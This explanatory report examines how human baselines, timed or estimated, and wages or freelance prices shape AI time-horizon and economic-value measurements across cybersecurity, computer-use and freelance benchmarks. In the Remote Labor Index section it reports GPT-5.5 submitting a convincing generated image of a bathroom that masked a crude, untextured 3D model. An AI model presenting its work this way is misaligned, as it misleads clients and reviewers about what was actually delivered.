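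Starting the clock when the competition opens can cause the opposite error, because the clock runs while a team solves other challenges, eats and sleeps. A team that first opens a challenge 20 hours in and solves it four hours later gets a recorded time of 24 hours. This matters most for hard challenges, which teams tend to leave until later.

First-solve times may therefore be much too short for easy challenges, which almost every team tries. For hard challenges, they may be too short by a smaller factor, or even too long. Such errors would exaggerate the ratio between hard and easy solve times and make the estimated doubling time too short.

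Another problem is that competitors in newer competitions may be using AI. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) describes a 24-hour campus competition where participants worked with an AI assistant the researchers supplied. A first-solve time from such an event measures how quickly people and AI solve a challenge together.

Human solve times for older challenges are more likely to have been set without AI help, but solutions to those challenges are often online, and models may have seen them in training. Few competitions offer both unaided times and unseen solutions.

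### The first cyber time horizon

Peters (2025), in *ai task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, applied METR's method to 552 tasks from five sets, ranging from terminal commands that take a second to the hardest Cybench challenge. Only Cybench had recorded human times for its tasks. Peters, a software engineer, estimated the times for the other competition challenges with AI help, using Cybench tasks as reference points. As a result, the first-solve times from Cybench's 40 tasks also influenced the estimates for many other tasks.

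The best models of mid-2025 had a 50% horizon of six minutes, which Peters compared with about 60 minutes in METR's software study. The gap is wider for o3, one of the models Peters tested, because METR put its horizon at 110 minutes.

Peters thought the speed of elite teams could explain much of the gap. The table supports this, since dividing six minutes by 0.11 gives 55 minutes. But that correction is too crude to apply to the whole study, because the shortest tasks were unrelated to competitions. Some of the gap may also be real. Peters suggests that security tasks give less feedback than programming and that one wrong step more often ruins the whole attempt. Each model got only one attempt per task, with at most 25 tool calls on the harder sets, which may have lowered its score.

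Petrov and Volkov of Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, measured human time differently in the same year. They let AI teams enter the 2025 edition of Cyber Apocalypse, whose previous edition had supplied some of Cybench's tasks. For the human times, they followed Hack The Box's method, which measures from when a participant first downloads a challenge's files or starts its server to when they submit the flag, and takes the median.

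By this measure, AI had a 50% horizon of about one hour, ten times Peters's figure. The horizon stayed within the same order of magnitude whether Petrov and Volkov counted only the top 1% of teams as experts or a much broader group. Using a typical member of the group, and starting the clock when that person opened the challenge, probably mattered more than how broad the group was.

But the human times can't account for the whole tenfold difference. The best AI team spent about 500 hours developing its agent, while Peters used a fairly simple one. The participants' clocks also kept running if they opened a challenge and then left it for another, which makes some of the human times too long. Like METR's averages, the median leaves out everyone who failed.

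### Professionals who worked on the tasks individually

Lyptus Research, an AI safety group, followed up on Peters's study and set out to replace the borrowed times with professionals' own. Its recruitment notice, *Cybersecurity Experts, AI Time-Horizons*, offered paid work on tasks matched to each person's skills. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 452*, ten offensive security professionals calibrated the time estimates for 291 tasks. Many of the task lengths are therefore still estimates, but professionals had checked them.

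An unsigned summary of the study, *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, gives a new range of task lengths for each set. The table compares these ranges with the ones Peters used.

| Task set | Peters, 2025 | Lyptus, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CyBashBench (terminal commands) | 1 to 30 seconds | 5 seconds to 5.6 minutes |
| NL2Bash (terminal commands) | 4 seconds to 4 minutes | 9.5 seconds to 18 minutes |
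| InterCode-CTF (school-level challenges) | 10 seconds to 10 minutes | 4.5 to 41 minutes |
| NYU CTF (university-level challenges) | 2 minutes to 6 hours | 35 minutes to 6.8 hours |
| Cybench (professional-level challenges) | 2 minutes to 25 hours | 37 minutes to 6.3 hours |

Lyptus's shortest time for a Cybench task is almost 19 times the shortest first-solve time, while its longest is a quarter of the longest first-solve time. This would be expected if first-solve times are too short for easy challenges and too long for hard ones. The gap between the easiest and hardest Cybench tasks is 9.5 doublings in first-solve times but only 3.3 in Lyptus's times.

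The comparison is rough, because Lyptus used barely half as many tasks as Peters even though it added two new sets. It may have left out the easiest and hardest Cybench challenges. Experts' estimates also tend to cluster around familiar lengths of time, and none of Lyptus's ranges exceeds a working day. But a different choice of tasks seems unlikely to explain why the shortest times rose in all five sets.

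Clark reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had 50% horizons of 3.1 and 3.2 hours using the new human times. That is about 31 times the six minutes Peters had found roughly eight months earlier. At Lyptus's recent doubling time of 5.7 months, eight months of progress would multiply the horizon by about 2.6. The remaining factor of 12 must come from the new human times, the new tasks, better test conditions and both models lying above Lyptus's trend. Nobody has separated these causes, though rerunning Peters's old results with the new task lengths would isolate the effect of the new human times.

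The number of tokens agents may use also affects the result. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when Lyptus raised the token limit from 2 million to 10 million. Part of that rise may come from retrying, because Lyptus reran only the tasks the model had failed, so the rerun could raise the model's score but not lower it.

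Lyptus also found slower growth. Peters found a doubling time of about five months for models released since 2019, while Lyptus found 9.8 months over almost the same period. First-solve times probably contributed by stretching the time scale, but the terminal commands mattered at least as much. The commands' longer times raised the horizons of the oldest models, which could complete few other tasks. For models released since 2024, Lyptus found a doubling time of 5.7 months, close to Peters's figure.

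The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, relies more on direct timing. It timed experts on over a third of the tasks in its main security suite and used expert estimates for the rest, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* AISI reports an 80% horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, with agents limited to 2.5 million tokens per task. In METR's data, 50% horizons are typically four to six times as long as 80% horizons, which would put Sonnet 4.5's 50% horizon at about one to one and a half hours. This is much closer to Petrov and Volkov's result than to Peters's, although the models and tasks differ.

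In February 2026, AISI estimated that the horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Its November 2025 estimate had been eight months. The newer estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then performed well above that trend.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 also reached the limit of what the suite could measure. Its longest task takes 12 hours. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and there are few human timings for those six. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. Without the token limit, success rates were too high for AISI to calculate a horizon.

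Competition logs still offer longer times than these, but nobody has shown how long one professional would need for a challenge that took the first team a day. Timing people with less specialised skills would not answer that question. In RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, technical users, some with a security background, found the harder competition challenges very difficult even with eight hours and a 2025 chatbot. Lyptus or AISI could have a few professionals work alone on the ten Cybench challenges with the longest first-solve times, and count only the time they spent working. Even a handful of successes would show whether the first teams took so long because the problems were hard or because they started late.

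## Human baselines for operating a computer

Few people can solve a hard hacking challenge, but almost everyone with a desk job can use a browser and a spreadsheet. Computer-use benchmarks test whether an AI agent can do the same through the screen, mouse and keyboard. Typical tasks include making Bing the default search engine and double-spacing two paragraphs. The agent looks at the screen, clicks or types, and repeats this until it declares the task finished. A program then checks the outcome, such as whether the saved file has the right contents.

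When the general skill is this common, it is less obvious who counts as an expert. Someone who has used computers daily for twenty years may never have opened GIMP, a free image editor. To darken a photo, they would have to search through the menus, while a regular GIMP user would go straight to the right one. In METR's terms, this is a gap in skill rather than context, because plenty of outsiders know GIMP.

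### Two student baselines

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *OSWorld*, presented 369 tasks on Ubuntu, a version of Linux. The tasks use programs such as Chrome, GIMP and the free office suite LibreOffice, and about a quarter need more than one program. The human participants were computer science students with basic computer skills who, according to the paper, had not seen the tasks or the software before. (That can hardly be true of Chrome.)

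*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) is an older benchmark that uses working copies of an online shop, a discussion forum, a code-hosting site and a shop's administration pages. For its human baseline, five computer science graduate students attempted 170 of its 812 tasks. Xie and colleagues later tried 100 WebArena tasks under the same conditions they used for their own tasks.

| | OSWorld | WebArena, original | WebArena, repeated |
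|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks attempted | 369 | 170 | 100 |
| Human success rate | 72.36% | 78.24% | 88% |
| Typical time | 112 seconds (median) | 110 seconds (average) | 35 seconds (median) |

WebArena's two times differ partly because one is an average and the other a median. If WebArena's times were as spread out as OSWorld's, a median of 35 seconds would correspond to an average of about 58. The remaining factor of almost two must come from the choice of tasks, the people doing them or a wider spread. So human times depend a good deal on who measures them, even for tasks this short.

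OSWorld's human baseline of 72.36% corresponds to 267 of 369 tasks, which suggests that one attempt per task counted. Chance would make this figure uncertain by about five percentage points in either direction, so the two decimal places mean little.

### Why people failed a quarter of the tasks

Zhou and colleagues examined recordings of the WebArena attempts and found that half of the 37 failures were near misses. In these, people misread the request and gave a travel distance instead of a travel time, gave a customer's name but not the email address, or left part of a form empty. If those attempts had counted as successes, the human success rate would have been about 89%. Zhou and colleagues also caution that other groups might do worse, since an average user may not know what a merge request is.

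On OSWorld, people solved 85% of the tasks that took less than a minute, 81% of those that took one to three minutes and 50% of the longer ones. Longer tasks are probably harder, but people also take longer when they get lost, so the slowest group includes some tasks where the participant struggled.

People did slightly worse on everyday programs, including Chrome and email (71%), than on GIMP and the code editor VS Code (73%), so unfamiliar software can't be the whole explanation. Ambiguous instructions and strict checks are likely causes too. About 8% of the tasks are deliberately impossible, usually because they ask for a feature the program lacks. The right response is to say so, but a newcomer can easily spend ten minutes looking for the feature.

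In *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025), two graduate students with reference solutions passed all 369 tasks. They used the forum answers and finished files behind the tasks to work out a short sequence of actions for each one, checked each other's work and carried out the actions until the scoring program accepted the result. An experienced user without those solutions would presumably score between 72% and 100%, but nobody has published that figure.

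A baseline from competent office workers would be cheap to obtain. At the students' pace, one person would need about 19 hours to do all 369 tasks, which would cost $950 to $1,900 at HCAST's hourly rates. A model that scores above 72% has beaten students who were mostly new to the programs, but without this baseline we don't know whether it has also beaten a competent office worker.

### Counting steps instead of seconds

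The sequences in OSWorld-Human are short, averaging from 2.8 actions for GIMP to 13.2 for LibreOffice's spreadsheet program. If each action takes three seconds, even the spreadsheet tasks would take a practised user about 40 seconds. The participants took a median of 112 seconds, so they probably spent most of that time reading, searching and checking.

In 2025, one agent took 12 minutes to double-space two paragraphs, a task that Abhyankar and colleagues think should take a person with introductory experience less than 30 seconds. The agents spent most of their time planning and checking with large models. The paper's headline finding is that the best agents used 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps as necessary. This range is an indirect estimate, obtained by dividing an agent's success rate of 41.4% by two efficiency scores, 15.6% and 9.6%, which also penalise steps wasted on failed tasks.

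Step counts are a poor substitute for measured human time. *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark that covers five operating systems, found that people needed the fewest steps on Android (46) and the most on macOS (89), yet Android tasks took 207 seconds on average and macOS tasks took 165. Waiting for programs to open and checking results take time without adding many steps.

*OS-Omni* also reports that its tasks take 1.8 times as long as OSWorld's, but this compares its own mean of 201 seconds with OSWorld's median. The spread of OSWorld's times implies a mean of about 185 seconds, which would make the two benchmarks' mean task times nearly equal.

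### Repaired tasks, unchanged human score

In July 2025, XLANG Lab, which maintains OSWorld, released a revised version called OSWorld-Verified. The lab says it fixed more than 300 problems, including websites that had changed, ambiguous instructions and unreliable checks. WebArena also has a repaired version, which *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) describes as having audited tasks and answers, and scoring programs that always give the same result for the same work.

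XLANG Lab does not appear to have repeated the human test. Its *OSWorld* page still gives a human score of 72.36%, and papers from 2026 still compare models with that figure. The most recent scores in the table come from Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, a copy of the official results.

| Who or what | Version of the tasks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Best model, 2024 | Original | 12.2% |
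| Students, 2024 | Original | 72.4% |
| Agent S2 with Gemini 2.5, 2025 | Original | 41.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, June 2026 | Repaired | 83.5% |
| Claude Fable 5, August 2026 | Repaired | 86.0% |
| Intelligence-Indeed Agent, August 2026 | Repaired | 90.2% |

People would probably also do better on the repaired tasks, since the repairs removed some of the ambiguity that leads people to make mistakes. If the human score rose by ten points, Fable 5 would be only slightly ahead of the students.

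The repairs also left many problems. *OSWorld*, Epoch AI's review of the benchmark, found serious errors in about 10% of tasks. If those tasks are impossible to pass, the 90.2% at the top of the leaderboard is already about as high as a model can legitimately score. A tenth of the tasks rely on live web data, and the maintainers had changed another tenth of the instructions since July, so even model scores from different months may not be comparable.

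A high score is also weaker evidence than it seems that an agent can operate software through the screen. Epoch AI found that about 15% of the tasks need only a text terminal, and that an agent can do much of the work in a further 30% with Python scripts. Xie and colleagues saw an early case when an agent told to cut a video clip with GIMP used a command-line tool instead. A computer science student could do the same, but most office workers could not. Using code in this way does make agents more useful in practice.

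### The fifty-fold gap of 2025

In July 2025, METR estimated that models available that March had time horizons about 50 times shorter for computer use than in other domains. Horizons in software and similar fields were then around 100 minutes, so the longest for computer use were about two minutes. Computer use was improving about as fast as the other domains but was roughly two years behind.

METR suggested poor tools as one cause of the short horizons. Xie and colleagues had found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of a sample of 550 failed OSWorld runs by agents using GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023. An agent would plan the right action, miss the button and then waste its remaining steps on the consequences. METR noted that this might not explain the short horizons on WebArena. The agents Zhou and colleagues tested there picked buttons by number from a text description of the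 page instead of aiming a mouse.

The gap depends directly on the students' times. METR had no results for individual OSWorld tasks, so it assumed a typical slope for the success curve (a β of 0.6 per doubling of task length) and found the horizon that would produce each agent's overall score. The leading agents of early 2025 solved about a third of the tasks, which puts their horizon a little below the benchmark's typical task length, whatever that length is. If the reference person had been a practised user who needed a third of the students' time, the same scores would have given a 150-fold gap.

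METR also divided every OSWorld time by 0.7236 to allow for human failures, which raised the times by 38%. It does not do this for its own software suite. Without the adjustment, the gap would have been closer to 70-fold. METR stressed that it was highly uncertain about OSWorld.

### A newer estimate from longer tasks

*OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) contains 108 much longer tasks, with a median human time of about 1.6 hours. Two annotators per task recorded the times, which are estimates for a skilled user. In one task, the agent files an expense claim using receipts, bank records and an old report, while new emails change what the claim should contain. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of these tasks, although it scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified.

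Applying METR's method shows that the two scores are less contradictory than they look. The table assumes that task lengths are roughly log-normal, with a spread that matches the published shares of short and long tasks. It again uses a β of 0.6.

| Benchmark | Median human time | Opus 4.8's success rate | Implied 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified | 1.9 minutes, or 2.6 with METR's adjustment | 83.5% | 16 to 22 minutes |
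| OSWorld 2.0 | 1.6 hours | 20.6% | 17 minutes |

The same calculation gives about one minute for the best OSWorld score of March 2025, so the horizon seems to have grown more than tenfold in 15 months. But software horizons also grew quickly. METR's 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6, an earlier model, is 33 to 45 times as long as these computer-use estimates, so the gap between software and computer use may have barely closed.

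If so, misclicks were not the main cause, because clicking improved greatly in the meantime. According to *OSWorld 2.0*, agents now handle basic control well but forget constraints, miss messages that arrive during the task and submit work without checking it. Some timing problems remain. For example, when a pop-up window keeps moving, an agent that works from occasional screenshots clicks where the close button used to be.

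The agreement between the two benchmarks is encouraging, but it depends heavily on the assumed slope. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of the tasks estimated at under 45 minutes. If those tasks typically take half an hour, the same slope gives both models a horizon of only about seven minutes.

*OSWorld 2.0* also questions whether human time is the right measure of difficulty, since agents often fail tasks that people finish quickly. Of the tasks estimated to take people under 30 minutes, 11.1% were easy for agents and 44.4% were hard. But the published percentages fit the benchmark's total of 108 tasks only if this group contains just nine tasks, of which one was easy and four were hard. Across the whole benchmark, tasks that take people longer were clearly harder for agents, so human time still seems to be a useful but imprecise measure.

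Newer models do considerably better. Steel, a website that tracks benchmark results, lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 41.7% on strict completion, which would imply a horizon of about an hour, but Anthropic modified some tasks and the grading for that run. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra earned 72.6% of the available partial credit, taking about 40 minutes per task according to a simulation of how long its steps would take. That is less than half the median human time. By contrast, *OSExpert* (March 2026) reported that agents took 5 to 50 times as long as human experts on its tasks.

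Human times are harder to obtain for longer tasks. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) estimates from document edit logs that its web research tasks take people about three hours each. The paper includes no controlled human baseline, and calculates that paying one person to do each task at $15 an hour would cost $4,950 in total.

*OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026) is stricter. Two people do each office task, and their recorded times include any revisions made after an expert rejects the work. A third person does the task if the slower time is more than 1.3 times the faster one. If individual times vary by a factor of 2, as in METR's baselines, about four in five tasks would need a third person.

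## Wages and freelance payouts as measures of task value

Evaluators often convert human working time into money because an employer deciding whether to use an agent compares costs. The same task can have three different monetary values. Its *labor cost* is the time a person spends on it multiplied by a wage. Its *price* is what a client paid for the finished work. Its *benefit* is what the work is worth to whoever uses it.

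Suppose a tree-care company commissions a one-minute animated advert. An animator who could earn $30 an hour elsewhere spends 20 hours on it, so the labor cost is $600. The company pays $800 for the advert, which might bring in $5,000 of extra profit or none.

An evaluator can record the hours and the price, but hardly anyone measures the benefit. The price is a lower bound on the benefit the client expected, since nobody willingly pays $800 for an advert they think is worth $500, but the client may have been wrong.

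### Converting METR's hours into dollars

In their 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues value an expert's time at $143.61 an hour, the average salary of an L4 engineer at Google divided by 2,000 working hours. At that rate, an eight-hour task costs $1,149 in labor. More than 80% of the agents' successful runs cost less than a tenth of what the expert's time would have cost.

Kwa and colleagues concluded from this only that developers could use much more computing on each task and still undercut people. The figure is a poor measure of what an employer would save, because it leaves out failed runs and the time someone spends checking the results. If half of an agent's runs fail and the failures cost as much as the successes, each success costs twice as much as a single run.

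The saving also depends on whose time the agent replaces. One crash in METR's own code took a maintainer 5 minutes to fix and an outside contractor 81 minutes. At $143.61 an hour, the labor cost was $12 for the maintainer and $194 for the contractor. METR could merge either fix without changes, so the benefit was the same. An agent that fixed the crash for a tenth of the contractor's cost would have cost $19, which is $7 more than the maintainer.

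Using the contractors' pay instead of a Google salary narrows the gap but does not eliminate it. At $50 to $100 an hour before bonuses, the 81 minutes cost $68 to $135. The comparison with contractors is less misleading on METR's self-contained task suite.

Multiplying every task's length by the same wage adds no information about difficulty, because a task that takes twice as long costs twice as much. The conversion is useful only for comparing people with something else that costs money, such as an agent.

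### GDPval and the cost of checking

OpenAI used wages to value a much wider range of work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine largest sectors of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, and the outputs include spreadsheets, slide decks and design files. The published scores use a subset of 220 tasks. Other experts in the same occupation compare a model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which.

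Each expert reported from memory how long the task had taken in real life, and reviewers from the occupation corrected figures that looked wrong. Patwardhan and colleagues then multiplied the hours by the median US wage for the occupation. On average, the 220 tasks take 404 minutes and cost $361 in labor. These averages are rough, since a separate table in the paper gives an average of 9.5 hours for the same subset. They acknowledge that median wages probably understate what such experienced people cost. At METR's rate, 404 minutes would cost $967.

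In October 2025, graders judged 47.6% of the work by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 to be as good as the professional's or better. Much stronger models have come out since, so the paper's scores are now less useful than its analysis of checking, which applies to any model.

OpenAI's GPT-5 produced its work 90 times faster than the experts, at 1/474 of the cost. But an expert needed 109 minutes on average to assess a result, at a cost of $86. Suppose an employer tries the model once, has an expert check the result, and has the expert do the whole task if the result isn't good enough. If *M* is the cost of running the model, *R* the cost of the review, *H* the cost of the expert doing the task and *w* the model's success rate, the average cost is

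$$M + R + (1-w)H$$

GPT-5 succeeded 39% of the time, so the average cost was about $307 instead of $361. This reduces the saving from 474-fold to 1.18-fold, and the gain in speed from 90-fold to 1.12-fold. With GPT-4o, which succeeded 12.5% of the time, the employer would have lost time and money.

Trying the model is worthwhile when *w* is greater than (*M* + *R*)/*H*. The table applies this rule to GDPval and to the crash in METR's code, ignoring the cost of running the model. Maintainers took an average of 3.5 minutes to review an attempt at one of METR's issues, and contractors took 8 minutes. At METR's wage, that time costs $8 and $19 respectively.

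| Who does and checks the work | Cost of doing it | Cost of one review | Success rate the agent needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR maintainer | $12 | $8 | 70% |
| METR contractor | $194 | $19 | 10% |
| GDPval expert | $361 | $86 | 24% |

An agent that succeeds half the time would save the contractor a lot of work but waste the maintainer's time. The 70% threshold is probably too high for this crash, because the 3.5-minute review time is an average over all the issues, and easy ones were quicker to review. The threshold also assumes that nobody reviews the maintainer's own code. If a colleague would spend 3.5 minutes reviewing that too, the agent needs to succeed only 41% of the time.

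Checking may also take less time than GDPval's 109 minutes, because the graders were reading each task for the first time, whereas someone who has commissioned work already knows what they asked for. And work that loses to an expert's can still be usable. Other experts rated only about 29% of GPT-5's losing results bad or catastrophic. An employer who needed only usable work could have accepted roughly 82% of GPT-5's output and finished 2.2 times as fast as without it.

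The formula leaves out the damage from a serious mistake that the reviewer misses. The experts called about 3% of GPT-5's losing results catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis. One such mistake could cost more than hundreds of successful tasks save.

### SWE-Lancer and "dollars earned"

Freelance platforms record what clients actually paid, so evaluators who use these records don't have to choose a wage. OpenAI's SWE-Lancer, from 2025, contains over 1,400 software jobs from Upwork, with payouts totaling more than $1 million. The client set the price of each job and sometimes raised it when nobody took the job.

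A higher offer is only a rough sign of difficulty. If a client offers $500 for a bug fix, gets no takers for three weeks and finally pays $2,000, freelancers may have seen that the bug was harder than it looked, or the few people who knew that kind of code may have been busy. The benchmark would record a $2,000 task in both cases.

SWE-Lancer also includes managerial tasks, in which a model chooses among several proposals for a job. The answer counts as correct if it matches the choice of the manager who originally hired for the job. This measures agreement with one manager, who might have rejected proposals that would have worked just as well.

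A model's "dollars earned" is the sum of the payouts on the tasks it passes. Nobody pays the model, and the total doesn't subtract the cost of running it or checking its work. The total also gives a $2,000 job as much weight as forty $50 jobs. According to *Can AI Freelancers Compete?* (2025), the leading models of the time could not solve most of the tasks, but that result is now mainly of historical interest.

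*Can AI Freelancers Compete?* presents a similar benchmark of over 1,100 automatically scored programming tasks. Its prices are estimates, so they don't show what any client was willing to pay. The published figures are also inconsistent. At the stated average of $306 per task, about 1,100 tasks would be worth roughly $340,000, but the paper gives a total of $1.6 million.

### The Remote Labor Index

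*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) gives both hours and prices for most of its 240 projects, so it can be used to check how closely the two are related. The finished projects come mostly from Upwork freelancers and include 3D product animations, floor plans, music and web games. Each comes with the client's brief, the input files and the freelancer's delivered work.

The freelancers reported their own hours and prices. If no client had paid for a project, the freelancer estimated a fair price for redoing it from scratch. The average project took 28.9 hours and cost $632.60, but a few very large projects raise both averages. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200.

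The price of a piece of work depends on the circumstances of the sale as well as on what the buyer gets. Mazeika and colleagues paid freelancers an average of $41 per project for copies of their past work. Selling a copy required almost no new work, so an animation could sell for $41 to a researcher even if the client who commissioned it had paid hundreds of dollars.

An AI agent passes a project if a majority of human evaluators judge that a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's. In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, passed six of the 240 projects, or 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by July 2026. Scale Labs, which runs the evaluations, has since listed Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.25% and GPT-6 Astra at 20.83%, a difference of one project.

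Better testing conditions explain part of the rise. The 2025 agents had at most $30 to spend on each project. In July 2026, Fable 5 had $150, up to 24 hours and a second agent that criticised its work.

Agents can rank differently by dollars earned than by number of projects passed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 each passed five projects in 2025, but Sonnet's were worth $1,280 and Grok's $858. Manus earned $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%, less than half its success rate. The most expensive project cost $22,500, so an agent that passed only that one would have earned 13 times as much as Manus. The count is therefore the more reliable measure when agents pass so few projects.

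The index also reports how much money AI would save if each project went to whichever was cheaper, the freelancer or the agent. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* explains that a project the agent fails counts as a saving of zero. In practice, the money spent on the failed attempt would be lost. If Fable 5 had spent its full $150 limit on every project, each of its 38 successes would have cost about $950, more than the average project's price. The real figure is lower, because the Center for AI Safety set the limit so that most projects would finish without reaching it.

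Checking takes much less time per success as agents improve. An evaluation took 11.4 minutes on average in 2025. At a 2.5% success rate, a client would have to check 40 pieces of work to find one they could accept, which would take 7.6 hours. At 21%, they would have to check about five, which would take less than an hour.

However, better work may take longer to check. In one floor-plan project, GPT-5.5 submitted a convincing picture of a bathroom that it had made with an image generator, while its 3D model was crude and untextured. A client who looked only at the picture would have missed this. An automated judge built by the Center for AI Safety accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted only 6.25%. The center attributes such errors to the judge's difficulty operating the professional software needed to inspect the files. For now, the cost of checking this kind of work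 is mostly human time.

### How well a price reveals the hours

The benchmarks' averages imply very different values for an hour of work. The last column shows how many hours SWE-Lancer's average payout of about $700 would buy at each rate.

| Source of the rate | Value of an hour | Hours in a $700 job |
|---|---|---|
| METR's Google salary | $144 | 5 |
| GDPval's median US wages | $54 | 13 |
| Remote Labor Index prices | $22 | 32 |

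A $700 payout could therefore pay for most of a working day or most of a working week. If the freelancers earned $22 an hour, using METR's wage to convert their prices into task lengths would make the tasks look far too short.

Price is more informative within a single market. In the Remote Labor Index, hours and prices have a correlation of 0.785 on a logarithmic scale, and both are roughly log-normal. One standard deviation of the hours is a factor of 3.9. Knowing a project's price reduces that to a factor of about 2.3, which makes price about as good a guide to hours as an expert's judgement. The correlation probably somewhat overstates how well price predicts hours, because the same people reported both figures, and a freelancer who had forgotten the hours may have worked them out from the price.

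Urgency causes some of the remaining error. If an online shop goes down on a Saturday night, its owner might pay $500 for a ten-minute restart. At $22 an hour, that price would imply about 23 hours of work. The owner is paying to avoid losing sales, so the price here is closer to the benefit of the restart than to its labor cost.

Freelancers can also charge too little for hard work. Someone who quotes $200 for what looks like a day's job and then needs 40 hours has earned $5 an hour. Because the price reflects their mistaken estimate, it understates the work that a record of the hours would show. A beginner may also underprice a job on purpose to get a first good review.

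Pay differs between countries even when the work is the same. A 3D model that takes ten hours might cost $150 from a designer who charges $15 an hour, and $600 from an equally fast designer in another country who charges $60. The freelancers behind the Remote Labor Index had earned an average of $23,364 over 2,341 hours on Upwork, or about $10 an hour. Low wages outside the US may be one reason this is far below GDPval's $54 an hour. METR uses a single wage for everyone, which prevents such differences from making one task look harder than another.

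The same freelancer's price for the same job can change over time, so a benchmark that keeps its original prices will gradually stop reflecting what the work sells for. Mazeika and colleagues did not adjust prices for inflation, although most of the projects with known dates were up to five years old. AI is also changing the market. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a UCLA study by Siddiq and Zhang of 2.26 million Upwork contracts. The study found that after ChatGPT appeared, demand fell by about 7% in the kinds of work most exposed to AI and shifted towards cheaper freelancers. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found larger budgets and more hours on AI-related projects.

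### Price and difficulty for AI

Even if a job's price perfectly matched the hours a person would need, it might not show how hard the job is for an agent. The Center for AI Safety tried to calculate time horizons from the Remote Labor Index but gave up because agents' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as human time increased. Agents could not transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, which a skilled person does quickly, but they finished in minutes some digital art and programming work that would have taken a person hours.

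The prices in the 2025 results fit this pattern. Manus's six successes were worth $287 each on average, more than the median project. If cheap projects were much easier for AI, Manus's successes would probably come mostly from the bottom of the price range. But six projects are very few, and even Fable 5's 38 successes are too few to rule out a gentle decline in success rate with project length.

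In GDPval, by contrast, models did best on tasks of under two hours and steadily worse on longer ones, as in METR's software suite. The difference may come from the mix of work. The Remote Labor Index includes a lot of animation, design and audio, where an agent's success may depend more on whether it can handle the medium at all than on how much work there is. Length could still matter among projects of the same kind. Comparing short animations with long ones, or short programming jobs with long ones, would test this.

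One of METR's issues was a request for simple comments in ten files. AI models kept failing it, but it was only $12 of labor for a maintainer, so those failures would barely have lowered the models' scores on a benchmark scored in dollars.

The jobs in these benchmarks are also easier to delegate than most paid work. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect higher scores on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index to go with greater practical usefulness. They don't expect those scores to show that AI can do a whole job, because the tasks are well defined and largely self-contained. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut GDPval's instructions to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. Writing the full instructions also takes a person's time, which neither benchmark includes in the cost of using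 an agent.

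## How baseline choices move time-horizon levels and growth rates

A task's measured length can differ depending on whether it comes from a contractor's recorded time, an expert's estimate or a first-solve time. The choice doesn't affect the doubling time if it changes every task's length by the same factor, but it does if that factor varies with task length.

### Uniform errors and errors that vary with length

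Suppose a task really takes a competent person *t* hours, but the evaluator records

$$t' = a\,t^{\gamma}$$

The factor *a* lengthens or shortens every task by the same proportion. An exponent γ above 1 increases the ratios between task lengths and one below 1 reduces them, so γ = 0.8 makes long tasks look too short relative to short ones.

Whether an agent succeeds doesn't depend on the length the evaluator wrote down. Rewriting the time-horizon formula in terms of the recorded length therefore gives

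$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big) = \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{\gamma}\big(\log(a h^{\gamma}) - \log t'\big)\right)$$

The curve now crosses 50% at *ah*<sup>γ</sup> instead of *h*. If the true horizon doubles every *D* months, it grows by a factor of 2<sup>*m*/*D*</sup> in *m* months, and the recorded horizon grows by a factor of 2<sup>γ*m*/*D*</sup>. The measured doubling time is therefore *D*/γ, whatever the value of *a*.

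In the example below, the true horizon starts at one hour and doubles every seven months. One evaluator times people who work twice as fast as intended on every task. Another times the one-hour tasks correctly but has a γ of 0.8.

| Month | True horizon | Every length halved | γ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 30 minutes | 1 hour |
| 7 | 2 hours | 1 hour | 1 hour 44 minutes |
| 14 | 4 hours | 2 hours | 3 hours 2 minutes |
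| 21 | 8 hours | 4 hours | 5 hours 17 minutes |
| Doubling time | 7 months | 7 months | 8.75 months |

A γ of 0.8 doesn't require a very large error. γ would be 0.8 over the range from one to eight hours if the people timed on eight-hour tasks were 1.5 times as fast as those timed on one-hour tasks.

Real errors need not follow a power law, but any two task lengths imply a value of γ. If the longer task is *R* times as long as the shorter one, and the evaluator overstates that ratio by a factor *k*, then

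$$\gamma = 1 + \frac{\log k}{\log R}$$

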